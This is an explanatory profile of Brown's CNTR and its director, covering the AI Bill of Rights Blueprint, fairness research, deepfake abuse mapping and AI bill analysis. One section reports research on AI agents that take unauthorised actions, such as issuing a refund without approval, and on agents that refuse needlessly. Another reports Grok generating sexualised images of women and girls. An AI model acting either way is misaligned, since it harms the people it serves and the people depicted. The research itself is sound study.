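# Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign and its director, Suresh Venkatasubramanian

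## What is the centre, how did it begin and who runs it?

The Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign (CNTR) is a research centre at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian directs the centre, which is part of the university's Data Science Institute. Its stated mission is to advance technologies that "center the needs and aspirations of all", particularly people whom technological development has underserved or marginalised. Its members study how software affects people, analyse proposed AI laws and write teaching material on the social aspects of computing. Before setting up the centre, Venkatasubramanian helped to write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House document published in October 2022. Both the centre and the Blueprint focus on harm to people, with little regard for how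 advanced the technology is.

### Automated decisions and who answers for them

An automated decision system is software that makes or helps make decisions about people, for instance on jobs, loans, benefits or bail. In bail cases, a court may use a program that converts a few facts about a defendant, such as age and earlier arrests, into a score meant to predict whether they will turn up for trial. The judge sees the score, and a bad one can mean weeks in jail for someone who has not been convicted.

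Such a program may be very simple. In Brown University's 2022 interview *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people*, Venkatasubramanian said that a spreadsheet whose score keeps someone locked up before trial is as bad as a sophisticated AI system that does the same. He also described a common worry that arrest records reflect the history of racial injustice in American criminal justice, so a system that learns from them picks up the bias, and wide use of the system spreads it.

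Algorithmic accountability means making those who build or use automated systems test them, explain them and answer for their effects. Before any judge relied on the bail score, somebody would have to check that it predicts missed court dates at all and that its mistakes do not fall mostly on one group. The defendant would learn that the score existed and have some way to contest it. Venkatasubramanian compares automated systems to medicines, cars and aircraft, which Americans trust because somebody tests them first. The Food and Drug Administration can keep an untested drug off the market, but no federal agency has that power over decision software in general.

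### From computational geometry to the White House

Venkatasubramanian's background is in theory, specifically algorithms and computational geometry, the study of efficient methods for problems about points, lines and shapes. According to his biography on CNTR's *Suresh Venkatasubramanian* page, he won a National Science Foundation award for work on the geometry of probability while at the University of Utah, and in 2017 a data engineering conference gave him a prize for earlier work on privacy that had lasted well. By 2022 he had spent almost a decade working on the social effects of algorithms.

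Alongside his research, he sat on the board of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Utah from 2017 to 2021, and on a Utah State Auditor's commission on privacy and discrimination. He also has direct experience with the bail example, having served on the research advisory council for New York City's "Failure to Appear" tool and on a similar council for a Pennsylvania court district.

Venkatasubramanian joined Brown in 2021. From May of that year until 15 August 2022, he was also Assistant Director for Science and Justice at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. Foundations seem to have paid for at least part of his time there. The Ford Foundation gave Brown $188,720 in July 2021 for an assignment to OSTP, and the MacArthur Foundation lists a 2021 grant to Brown of $202,874 for a faculty member to work at OSTP on AI, with a focus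 on equity and justice. Neither foundation names the person, but the dates and subject closely fit him. Both foundations later funded the centre.

Venkatasubramanian has held the named chair of Dean's Professor of Data Science and Computer Science since 1 July 2026. Brown's computer science department announced the appointment in *Peihan Miao, Chen Sun, And Suresh Venkatasubramanian Receive Named Professorships*. He is also Professor of Humanities, and he and the historian Holly Case lead a humanities lab on AI that runs from 2024 to 2027.

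Venkatasubramanian was interim director of Brown's Data Science Institute until July 2025, when the chemist Brenda Rubenstein took over for a three-year term, according to the institute's *DSI Welcomes New Director, Brenda Rubenstein* (2025). Some Brown pages since then name Case as deputy director and others name Venkatasubramanian. The institute's *People* page lists both as deputy directors, along with a third, the biologist Sohini Ramachandran, who ran the institute before Venkatasubramanian.

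### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

OSTP published the Blueprint on 4 October 2022. It runs to 73 pages, of which the five principles take up very few. The launch text, by Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, mentions several real cases without sorting them by principle, but most of them sort easily enough:

- Safe and effective systems. Technology should work, and its makers should find out whether it does. Police wrongly arrested several fathers because of facial recognition.
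- Protection from algorithmic discrimination. An AI system assumed that Black patients were at lower risk of kidney disease, which blocked some of them from a transplant.
- Data privacy. Systems should collect only the data they need, and people should have a say in its use. None of the launch cases is mainly about this; an employer's program that logs every keystroke would be an obvious one.
- Notice and explanation. Older Americans lost health benefits after a change to an algorithm. Under this principle they would know that a program had made the cut, and why.
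- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback. Video surveillance software led to a false accusation of cheating against a student, who needs a person able to look at the case and put it right.

The rest of the document is a technical companion that covers, for each principle, why the problem matters, what a responsible developer or agency should do about it, and where someone is already doing so.

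Alondra Nelson, then a deputy director of OSTP, made the project public in an October 2021 op-ed. Venkatasubramanian described the following year to Justin Hendrix in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a discussion for the online magazine Tech Policy Press. The team met separately with companies, advocacy groups and a group of high school students. It held public panels on topics such as health and criminal justice, and issued a formal request for information about biometrics, meaning technologies that identify or judge people by their faces, voices or bodies. It also tested draft ideas with federal agencies to see whether the advice made sense for their work. Getting the agencies comfortable with the text was one reason the project took so long.

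Venkatasubramanian is probably best described as one of the document's several authors, and there is no good basis for crediting him with particular passages. The research institute Data & Society, on whose board he sits, calls him a co-author, while Brown calls him an adviser. He talks of "a whole team of us". The launch text carries three other names, and he had left OSTP seven weeks before it came out.

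He speaks with special warmth about the decision to leave AI undefined. The Blueprint covers automated systems, and the law firm Perkins Coie quotes its definition: "any system, software, or process that uses computation" to determine outcomes or aid decisions, among other things. That alone would cover almost everything with a chip in it, so the team added a second condition, that the system could affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services. This condition would mostly exclude a spam filter but still includes the bail spreadsheet.

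Part of the argument for this is that a definition of AI can be evaded. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that logistic regression, a statistical method far older than the current boom, gets called AI when a company wants to sell it and ordinary statistics when an agency would rather not report it. He thought the European Union had made "a big mistake" by trying to define AI in its law and would struggle to make the definition work. The EU did settle on a definition, and passed its AI Act in 2024. The drawback of the American approach is that nobody can look up whether a product is covered, because somebody has to judge its effects first. Venkatasubramanian admitted that this confused people who wanted a list of good and bad technologies.

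### A bill of rights without legal force

Despite its title, the Blueprint created no rights that people could enforce in court. In *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), the HR Policy Association highlighted the statement that it "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", and interpreted the word "blueprint" as a step back from what the White House had first called for.

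Several reporters were disappointed too. Khari Johnson of WIRED objected that the document was not binding and left out the large technology companies, and Protocol ran Kate Kaye's article under a headline about the lack of specific recommendations. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022), published on launch day, argued that voluntary guardrails are unlikely to hold as long as some companies push ahead regardless while others try to develop AI responsibly.

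Hendrix asked Venkatasubramanian and Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution fellow who had written about the Blueprint in Lawfare, about the press criticism. Engler broadly supported the Blueprint. He thought it mattered that a White House had, for the first time, detailed what algorithms could do to civil liberties, which the first Trump administration had not done despite issuing two executive orders on AI. He also liked leaving enforcement to the agency that knows each field. Housing officials working on automated property appraisal, for example, could deal with human appraisers at the same time.

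But he thought that calling a long advisory paper a bill of rights was "probably a communications error". He also said that the accompanying list of agency actions had gaps in university admissions and insurance, and a large one in law enforcement, and that some agencies lacked the powers the plan required. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, could pursue an employer that used hiring software from a company such as HireVue, but not HireVue itself. Venkatasubramanian answered that an office in the Department of Labor could set hiring conditions for any company with federal contracts. That is true, but it leaves out employers without such contracts.

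Venkatasubramanian accepted the larger criticism that the Blueprint has no legal force, but disputed the conclusion critics drew from it. OSTP makes no laws or regulations, and its staff could not even talk to regulators without lawyers present. He argued that the document might never have appeared if the team had held out for a statute. He called it a start and hoped that agencies, companies and state legislatures would gradually turn its principles into rules. According to the legal site JD Supra, many of the provisions reflect protections already in the Constitution or existing law. This gives his position some further support, because those protections are binding even if the Blueprint is not.

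The reply seems right about OSTP's powers. It is a weaker answer to the worry about companies that push ahead regardless, because companies lost nothing by ignoring the Blueprint. The defence depends on a prediction that others would write the principles into law.

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* ceased to be a working federal document after the change of president in January 2025. Its launch page is now in the Biden White House archive, marked as historical material "frozen in time", and the ACLU of Massachusetts keeps a copy, dated that month, of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's page on it. Because the Blueprint had no legal force, the new administration had nothing to repeal. The states can still adopt its principles. Venkatasubramanian hoped in 2022 that sympathetic state legislators would do so, and much of the centre's later work on AI bills has been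 at state level.

### When the centre began

Brown's own accounts give two different years for the founding, and the centre had attracted money before either of them.

In October 2022, The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown professor Suresh Venkatasubramanian tackles societal impact of computer science* reported that he planned to set up the centre with help from Leah Rosenbloom, a doctoral student. Rosenbloom described its purpose more bluntly than the official mission statement does, saying that a lot of technology existed to make money and to help governments control people, and that she saw the centre as "a resistance to that". That same year, the MacArthur Foundation gave $40,000 towards a workshop on putting the Blueprint into practice, and described the centre as if it already existed.

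In February 2023 Brown's faculty voted to create the Data Science Institute from 1 July. The institute would be built on two centres, an established one for computational molecular biology and Venkatasubramanian's, which The Brown Daily Herald's *Faculty vote to establish Data Science Institute* (2023) still called "proposed". A month later he referred to the centre by name in testimony to a US Senate committee. In December 2024 the computer science department's magazine said that Brown had announced the founding "last year", meaning 2023. But CNTR's report on its first anniversary party, held in April 2025, gives April 2024 as the founding date.

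These dates are consistent if the centre was planned in 2022, was announced and received its first general funding in 2023, and started work as an organisation in April 2024. Brown does not state this sequence explicitly. If a single date is needed, April 2024 is the one the centre itself uses.

### People and money

CNTR's permanent staff is small. Its *People* page lists four people under leadership: Venkatasubramanian, the programme manager Meredith Mendola, a coordinator for communications and events, and an executive assistant. Mendola also directs product work on AISLE, the centre's project for collecting and analysing US bills about AI.

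The centre also has nine "core collaborators", all Brown academics. Tomo Lazovich, who teaches AI governance, is AISLE's policy director. Serena Booth, a computer scientist, co-chairs a subcommittee on AI and algorithms with Venkatasubramanian at the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in the field. Diana Freed works on online safety for vulnerable people, and Harini Suresh is another computer scientist. Julia Netter, who teaches philosophy and computer science, coordinates the university's programme in socially responsible computing. The others are Case, Ramachandran, the anthropologist Kim Fernandes and Kim Gallon of Africana studies. This range of fields gives some support to the centre's claim to be interdisciplinary.

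According to CNTR (2026), affiliated faculty grew from six to seventeen in the academic year 2025–26. The figure of six is a little doubtful, since the anniversary report already listed nine in spring 2025. Affiliates lend time to projects, so seventeen of them are far from equivalent to seventeen salaried staff. Student numbers may be a better measure of the centre's size. It had five doctoral students at the anniversary and now lists ten, along with more than fifty undergraduates, many of whom work on AISLE or on teaching materials.

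The grants whose amounts are public come from two foundations.

| Funder | Year | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MacArthur Foundation | 2022 | $40,000 | Workshop on the Blueprint |
| MacArthur Foundation | 2023 | $300,000 over four years | Flexible support |
| Ford Foundation | 2023 | $275,000, to July 2026 | Core support |
| MacArthur Foundation | 2025 | $450,000 over three years | Flexible support |
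| Ford Foundation | 2025 | $275,000, to July 2027 | Core support |

That makes $1.34 million, nearly all of which the centre can spend on its general work. The Media and Democracy Fund also backs the centre. The Public Interest Technology University Network, a group of universities that promotes careers in public-interest technology, has supported a student fellowship connected with the centre.

The centre's news often mentions $20 million from the National Science Foundation, about fifteen times the total in the table. That money supports a separate Brown institute, ARIA, which Venkatasubramanian co-founded and which studies AI assistants for mental and behavioural health.

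### Teaching

Michelle Ding, now a doctoral student at the centre, was an undergraduate when she proposed its oldest teaching project, the Socially Responsible Computing Handbook. The handbook is an online collection of short primers and reading lists on the social effects of computing, designed for lecturers and student assistants to use in their teaching. By spring 2025 more than 20 students in three research teams had built it jointly with Netter's programme. The second year of work brought large updates to the modules on accessibility, privacy and AI.

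The AI and policy summer school brings together graduate students in computing from around the United States for two weeks to learn how AI policy works. They also travel to Washington to talk to congressional offices. The first session, in 2025, had 267 applicants for 14 places. Brown's Watson School joined as a sponsor for the second, in July 2026.

Venkatasubramanian advises the Paragon Policy Fellowship, a student organisation. Jenn Wang, a Brown computer science student, thought of it with her friend Kayla Huang while she was an intern at the White House. It pairs each team of six to eight students with a state or local government for a semester. *Brown CS Student Jenn Wang Receives A PIT-UN Grant* (Stuart-Cunningham, 2024) reported that it had placed 142 students in eight states by October 2024. One team wrote a framework for buying AI systems for the city of Lebanon, New Hampshire,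 whose technology review committee has about three members. Another contributed to Georgia's standards on generative AI, which were to apply to 40,000 state employees. The $90,000 from the university network was to pay for 150 more fellows and a guide for other institutions that want to copy the scheme, which Venkatasubramanian is helping to oversee with academics from Arizona State and Howard universities.

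Venkatasubramanian also teaches ordinary courses. His autumn 2026 course is called "So you think you want to govern AI?", and his spring 2027 course is on fairness in automated decision making.

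## What does its research on algorithmic accountability study and find?

The centre's research agenda goes back to papers that Venkatasubramanian co-wrote at the University of Utah. One proposed a mathematical test for discrimination in data and a way to repair the data. Another, about four years later, argued that such repairs often fail to address the underlying problem, and used the first paper as an example.

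### Testing data for disparate impact, and repairing it

In US law, a selection process has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but its outcomes differ widely between groups, whether or not anyone intended the difference. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court stopped an employer from hiring on the basis of intelligence tests and high school diplomas, both of which were strongly correlated with race.

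The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has a rule of thumb for spotting such cases, known as the four-fifths or 80% rule. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned it into a formula. A set of decisions has a disparate impact if:

Pr(selected | disadvantaged group) ÷ Pr(selected | advantaged group) ≤ 0.8

Suppose an employer hires 30% of the women who apply and 50% of the men. The ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, so the employer fails. If the men's rate stayed the same, the employer would have to hire more than 40% of the women to pass.

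Software is harder to check when a company refuses to show it to anyone, so the paper proposes examining the data that goes into it. If nobody can work out an applicant's sex from the rest of the file, software that uses only the rest of the file cannot produce very different results for men and women. The auditor therefore trains a program to guess each applicant's sex from that data and measures its balanced error rate, which is the average of its error rates on men and women and would be 50% for random guessing.

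Feldman and colleagues proved that disparate impact is possible only if some program can get this error down to 1/2 − β/8, where β is the share of the disadvantaged group that gets selected. In the hiring example, β is 0.3 and the threshold is 46.25%. A crude program that guesses "man" for everyone hired and "woman" for everyone rejected would misclassify 50% of the men and 30% of the women. Its average error of 40% is below the threshold, so the data fails the test. Better learning software can discriminate in subtler ways, but it also makes the test better at detecting discrimination.

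The test gets weaker as β falls, because the threshold moves towards 50%. According to the paper, a company could exploit this by interviewing many people from the disadvantaged group and hiring few of them.

If the data fails, the repair works like this:

1. Take one numerical column, such as test scores, and split it by group.
2. Rank people within their own group.
3. At each rank, find the median of the groups' scores. With two groups this is the midpoint.
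4. Give that score to everyone at that rank.
5. Do the same for the other columns, but leave the recorded outcomes alone.

The paper illustrates this with invented SAT scores. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both at the 95th percentile of their own group, so both get 625. The order within each group stays the same, but the score no longer reveals anyone's sex. A partial repair moves scores only part of the way, so at half strength the woman would get 687.5 and the man 562.5.

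In his remarks to *The AI Insight Forum on Innovation* (2023), a US Senate meeting, Venkatasubramanian said that IBM widely distributes a system containing one of the methods he developed. He didn't name the method, but it is almost certainly this repair, which IBM's open-source toolkit AI Fairness 360 includes as a component called Disparate Impact Remover.

Repaired data is less useful for predicting outcomes, and how much less depends heavily on the data. The paper measured usefulness as one minus the balanced error rate in predicting the recorded outcome. On census records of 48,842 people, with sex as the protected attribute and income as the outcome, full repair reduced usefulness from about 74% to 72%. On 1,000 German credit records, with age as the protected attribute, it fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than chance.

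Feldman and colleagues replied that partial repair lets the user choose how much accuracy to give up, and in their comparisons it was more accurate than rival methods at the same level of fairness. They also argued that the recorded outcomes may be wrong. If past managers discriminated, a program that predicts their decisions less accurately may be an improvement. This second argument is good when the outcome is someone's past judgement, but much weaker when it is an event such as a missed loan payment. A lender also could not use a score that is essentially random.

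The full repair also has a legal problem, since the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests by race or sex, which is more or less what the repair does. One of the paper's datasets comes from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because its results differed by race. The paper's best answer is that the repair can use groups other than the protected ones. Texas, for instance, admits the top ten percent of each high school class to its state university, and the school a student attended correlates with race. This avoids sorting people by race, but it reduces racial gaps only to the extent that schools are segregated. The test for disparate impact doesn't have the legal problem, because it changes nobody's score.

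### Why predictive policing returns to the same streets

The repair treats data as a fixed table, but in policing the software's decisions determine what data it gets next. Predictive policing programs use past crime records to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols then produce new records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied this loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* using an urn model, a standard device in probability theory.

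The urn holds red balls for district A and black balls for district B, one for each recorded crime. Each day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the only officer to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added, which makes a return visit more likely. Nobody records anything in the other district that day.

When the two districts have identical crime rates, the urn's long-run mix of colours is random and does not reflect those equal rates. The odds of each mix depend on the balls the urn started with. If it starts with one of each colour, every possible split is equally likely.

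Unequal rates make the problem worse. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the urn eventually sends every patrol to B, though with rates this close the drift would be extremely slow. The problem also appeared over a realistic period when Ensign and colleagues ran the model with data from Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier study. They compared the district with the most recorded drug incidents, 609, with a randomly chosen one that had 7. Estimates of actual drug use were far closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so the first district should have received 61% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the model shifted to sending every patrol there.

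Crimes that residents report help reduce the error because police learn about them no matter where officers patrol. When these crimes had the same weight as crimes that officers discovered, the error shrank but did not disappear.

The proposed correction throws away records in proportion to patrols. If 90% of patrols go to A, the department ignores 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. In the urn model, a second ball is drawn after each discovery, and a new one is added only if the two colours differ. The chance of adding a ball for A is then (A's share) × (A's crime rate) × (B's share), and for B it is (B's share) × (B's crime rate) × (A's share). The shares cancel in the ratio, so balls are added in proportion to the true crime rates. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

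The correction only filters the data going into the software, so a police department could apply it without seeing the code. The team tested it on a simulation of PredPol, a commercial program that models crimes somewhat like earthquakes with aftershocks. The share of patrols sent to each area swung widely from one simulated year to the next without the filter, but with it the share fluctuated around the correct value, though still noisily.

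These results assume that officers find crime, and residents report it, at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and cite considerable evidence against it. If officers are quicker to make arrests in one district than in another, the filter will preserve that bias. The result is best taken as proof that the loop occurs even when the police behave perfectly, and is much less reliable as a guide to fixing a real department.

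### Five traps for mathematical fairness

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) criticises attempts to make software fair by treating it as a box with inputs and outputs. It calls on designers to take a sociotechnical view, which also covers the people and institutions using the software. Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler co-wrote the paper, which several times cites their own work on disparate impact as an example of what it criticises. It describes five traps in this approach, mostly using the bail scores that courts rely on as its example.

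The framing trap is to leave out part of the system. A company might guarantee that its bail score keeps racial differences below some percentage. But a judge decides whom to detain, and if the judge overrides the score more often for one group, racial differences in those decisions can exceed that percentage.

The portability trap is the mistake of reusing a tool in a setting it wasn't designed for. Programmers value code that works anywhere, and they can use the same prediction method for loans, hiring and reoffending. But what counts as fair differs across these uses, and can differ even between two court districts.

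The formalism trap is treating a mathematical formula as a complete definition of fairness. Under disparate impact law, failing the four-fifths rule is only the first step. The employer can respond that the requirement is job-related and necessary for the business, and the worker can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminates less. Selbst and colleagues say it is incorrect to treat the 80% threshold as the entire doctrine. Formulas can also conflict, and mathematics cannot determine which one to use. The news organisation ProPublica called the COMPAS risk score unfair because its error rates differed by race, while the company behind it called it fair because its accuracy was equal across groups.

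The ripple effect trap is forgetting that people react to the software. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or they may resent it. Defendants may lie on a questionnaire that asks how many of their friends have been arrested. In sentencing, a score for dangerousness can crowd out other aims, such as rehabilitation, simply because those aims have no score.

The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be software. For example, a court that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release everyone charged with a non-violent offence, and then it wouldn't need software to score them.

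These count against purely mathematical fixes because each concerns something outside the formula, so improving the formula would not address it. The policing correction, for example, has correct algebra but assumes that officers record crime evenly and that patrols should follow crime.

An obvious objection is that judges without software are biased too. The paper accepts this, and says that designers should compare any new tool with the existing human process. It also concedes that nobody can design for every social situation, and suggests starting with at least one social element in the model, such as the judge. Its main recommendation is a checklist that goes through the traps in reverse, beginning with whether to build anything. This seems sensible, but the paper supports it with argument and examples, and doesn't test whether tools designed this way treat people any better. Measurement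 is still necessary, since many of these disparities would be hard to notice without something like the four-fifths rule.

### Mapping the technology behind fake intimate images

The centre's study *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which CNTR features on its home page, examines AI-generated sexual images made or shared without the consent of the person shown, most often a woman or girl. It starts from the wider system, much as the 2019 paper recommends. Ding and Suresh (2025) had earlier identified nearly 200 "nudifying" programs, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude within minutes.

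The newer paper argues that efforts to stop the abuse fail because each targets a single app, site or image, which another soon replaces. The team drew on more than a hundred sources, including academic papers, journalism, court cases and companies' terms of service, and sorted the technologies involved into 11 categories with five roles. They included a technology only when several sources documented its part in the abuse.

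| Role | Technologies | Example from the sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creation | Training datasets, AI models, AI interfaces | The 2019 app DeepNude could not produce images of men, because its training images were all of women |
| Distribution | Distribution channels | Eleven websites carried fakes of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women |
| Discovery | Deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | A 2026 investigation found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's |
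| Infrastructure | Developer platforms, critical service providers | Amazon and Cloudflare provided services to 62 of 85 nudifier sites |
| Monetisation | Payment processors | In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked payment companies to cut off sellers |

The team applied the map to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which produced thousands of sexualised images of women and girls on the social network X from late December 2025. On 9 January 2026 X restricted the chatbot to paying subscribers, but journalists found that free users could still make the images through Grok's website and app. In the study's terms, X had restricted only one of the interfaces to the model.

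They also read the federal law and 63 state laws by hand. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove a reported image within 48 hours. Most of the state laws punish individuals, and only five of the 63 (7.9%) explicitly target technology companies or tools. Two of those five, in California and New York, cover platforms or websites, as the federal act already does. The other three, in Tennessee, Arkansas and Texas, cover the tools that create the images. Tennessee's law depends on what a tool was designed for and Arkansas's on what somebody used it for, so a nudifier that nobody has used yet might be illegal only in Tennessee. Minnesota passed a law against nudification services in May 2026.

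The 7.9% figure counts laws and doesn't measure how well they work, and Ding and colleagues had to use some judgement to decide which technology each law covers. A bigger limitation is that the map doesn't show where to intervene, and its examples support different conclusions. Mr.DeepFakes, a site with over 650,000 users, shut down in May 2025 after one service provider dropped it. But when the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another platform, Hugging Face. Ding and colleagues recommend research on these knock-on effects. They also note that nobody has established which AI models the nudifier apps run on. Pressure on hosting and payment companies could also harm lawful customers, which the study doesn't address.

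### When an AI agent should stop

Victor Ojewale, a doctoral student whom Venkatasubramanian advises, works on auditing and evaluation. An audit is a structured test of how a system behaves, preferably by someone independent of its maker. In May 2026, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian won the best paper award for "What Benchmarks Don't Measure: The Case for Evaluating Abstention Competence in Autonomous Agents" at a workshop on evaluating AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as sending emails or changing files.

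Most tests of agents measure only whether the agent finished the task. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian told Brown CS that this ignores whether it should have started. For example, an agent might be told to refund a customer, with no order number and no sign that anyone approved the payment. If it guesses the order and pays, an ordinary test may record a success. They call this tendency to go ahead anyway compliance bias. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which develops the same argument, attributes the bias to training on human feedback, benchmark scores and product metrics, which all reward an agent for proceeding. The paper proposes that an agent should check its preconditions and, if one is missing, take a specific recovery step and leave an auditable record.

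An agent that refuses everything would never make an unauthorised payment, so a test must also penalise needless refusals. The pair devised three measures intended to capture both safety and usefulness, and applied them to seven families of models. Some models acted too readily and others refused too much. Only a set of checks outside the prompt, which the pair had built themselves, fixed both problems at once. This suggests that telling a model to be careful tends to replace one problem with the other.

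That result is interesting but early. According to its call for papers, ACM CAIS's *RLEval* workshop (2026) took four-page papers, encouraged work in progress and allowed a week between the submission deadline and its decisions. External checks are also inherently limited to enforcing conditions that somebody thought of beforehand.

*AgentAbstain*, a July 2026 paper by other researchers, also argues that existing evaluations mostly measure task success, and warns that agents may take irreversible actions when instructions are ambiguous or a tool fails. Its benchmark uses paired tasks and covers eight kinds of situation in which an agent should hold back. Some of these arise only after the agent has started work, so a check at the outset would miss them.

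The centre has also begun work on auditing large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Its summary of the 2025–26 academic year lists new collaborations with "various organizations" to assess how these models behave and to design effective audit methods. The summary does not name the partners or report any findings.

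## How does the centre analyse proposed AI laws?

Venkatasubramanian had hoped that state legislators would turn the Blueprint's principles into law, and by 2023 AI bills were appearing in statehouses across the country. That year the centre began AISLE, the AI Legislation Evaluation Project, to analyse them. When it launched the project's website, the centre said that some of the early bills were substantial, while others contained little beyond the word "AI" in the title. The team wanted one set of questions that would fit any bill, so that people could compare two bills, two drafts of the same bill, or bills from one year to the next.

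### From a bill to a profile

The data team gathers bill texts from legislative databases and cleans them, and the policy team picks which bills to examine. Trained students then read each chosen bill and fill in a questionnaire of mostly yes-or-no questions. The website turns their answers into a public bill profile. The profile gives the percentage of "yes" answers in each category and plots the percentages on a spider graph, which has one spoke per category.

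The centre uses HB 1782, a Hawaii bill on AI and the protection of minors, as an example. The bill's profile shows a lot of data protection and some accountability. It also lists answers to a few "key questions", which the team considers the most important in the bill's strongest category. One answer is that HB 1782 would create a private right of action, which lets people sue a company themselves instead of waiting for a state official to do it.

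The graph gives a reader useful information in seconds, but a bill's score in a category depends partly on where the team filed each question. For example, the questionnaire counts a private right of action under data protection, though such a right can enforce almost any kind of rule. The graph also can't show that HB 1782 is about children, because there is no category for child safety. A reader has to get that from the title and summary. This gap matters more now than it did in 2023. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reported that states were turning towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection, and the first two have no category of their own.

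### What the first 23 bills showed

The team tried the first version of the questionnaire, from March 2025, on 23 bills. According to CNTR's *Understanding AI Legislation*, 95% of the bills defined AI or automated decision systems, and most of the definitions were close to established ones. Only 30% defined anything related to generative AI, which produces text or images.

The team counted a category as well covered if at least half of the answers in it were "yes". No bill covered every category well. Accountability, bias and institutions were each well covered in ten bills, but data protection was well covered in only one, and many states deal with it in separate privacy bills. Few bills had much on jobs. At the state level, 68.8% of bills covered at least half of the categories well, compared with 14.2% at the federal level.

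These percentages are less precise than they look because they come from so few bills. The bill list from CNTR (2025) has 16 state bills and seven federal ones, so 68.8% is eleven bills and 14.2% is one. If two more federal bills had met the threshold, the federal figure would have tripled. The mix of bills also differs. Two of the seven federal bills are about jobs and the workforce, while three of the state bills are general measures on automated decision tools, the subject of most of the questions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether states in general write broader AI bills than Congress.

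The number of "yes" answers needed to reach the 50% line also varies by category. The questionnaire that CNTR (2025) published has 35 numbered questions on accountability and four on institutions, excluding follow-up questions. A bill needs 18 "yes" answers to cover accountability well and only two to cover institutions well. One disputed answer changes the institutions score by 25 percentage points and the accountability score by less than three.

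The centre acknowledged that the 23 bills did not represent AI legislation as a whole and that it had left out bills on facial recognition and surveillance. It had few scorers, most with a background in policy, and it warned that their biases or inconsistencies could have affected the results.

### The portal and the students who score bills

The public portal opened on 2 March 2026 with a library of over 5,000 bills, about 100 of which had profiles. The evaluators were 17 undergraduates and five graduate students. According to the centre's latest published count, 25 students scored 136 bills between January and May (CNTR, 2026). A second group worked through longer bills in the summer, so the total is probably higher now.

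Brown University described the new questionnaire as having 159 questions in six categories: accountability and transparency, data protection, bias and discrimination, education, synthetic content, and the labour force. The centre's launch announcement gave 158 questions in seven categories. Brown's list most likely omits institutions, which the centre includes when it names all seven. Nobody has explained the extra question, but it matters little because the team keeps revising the questionnaire.

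The students belong to the centre's Legislation Lab. Undergraduates from any university can apply. They need no experience of AI policy but are expected to work four to five hours a week over the summer, according to CNTR's *Legislation Lab* page. The first group spent a week on training and practice bills, and then each student scored about two bills a week for 12 weeks. The centre also recruits law students, policy fellows and graduate researchers as "advanced scorers". It counts a bill as finished once at least one graduate student and two undergraduates have scored it.

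Having three readers is a clear improvement on the first version, and a glossary helps them read the questions in the same way. But their disagreements only show if somebody measures them, and in its account of the first group, the centre doesn't report how often the readers agreed or which questions they disagreed on. Some questions leave plenty of room for disagreement. In the 2025 version, scorers had to decide whether a bill "mentions or implies" a right to privacy, and two careful people could easily differ on what a bill implies.

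The 136 scored bills are less than 3% of the library. The policy team chooses which bills to score, so averages across the profiles can't be taken as averages for AI bills in general. The team hopes to find large-scale trends once it has enough profiles, and choosing at least some of the bills at random would help.

The total number of AI bills depends heavily on who is counting. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) counted 210 state bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, while other trackers found over 1,000 AI bills that year. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) put the number under consideration in statehouses in 2026 at more than 1,500. To deal with this, the University of Denver's CAID uses one colour in its *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker* for bills mainly about AI and another for bills in which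 AI is a tool within some other policy area.

### Sorting 1,804 bills by computer

Students can't read thousands of bills, so the centre has also worked with the ACLU on software to read them. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, their joint report (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2025), came out in January 2026 and covers 1,804 bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Of these, 240 were federal and 176 were from New York, the most of any state.

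The team searched for about fifty keywords, such as "facial recognition" and "large language model". It included any bill that used the phrase "artificial intelligence" or "automated decision" even once. Other bills needed at least four keyword matches, or a high number of matches for their length. This excluded an Arizona bill on pornography that mentions facial recognition once. The team couldn't just search for "AI", partly because *ai* is a Hawaiian word and "AI/AN" is a common abbreviation for American Indian and Alaska Native. It also excluded budget bills and the bills of Puerto Rico's legislature, which are generally in Spanish.

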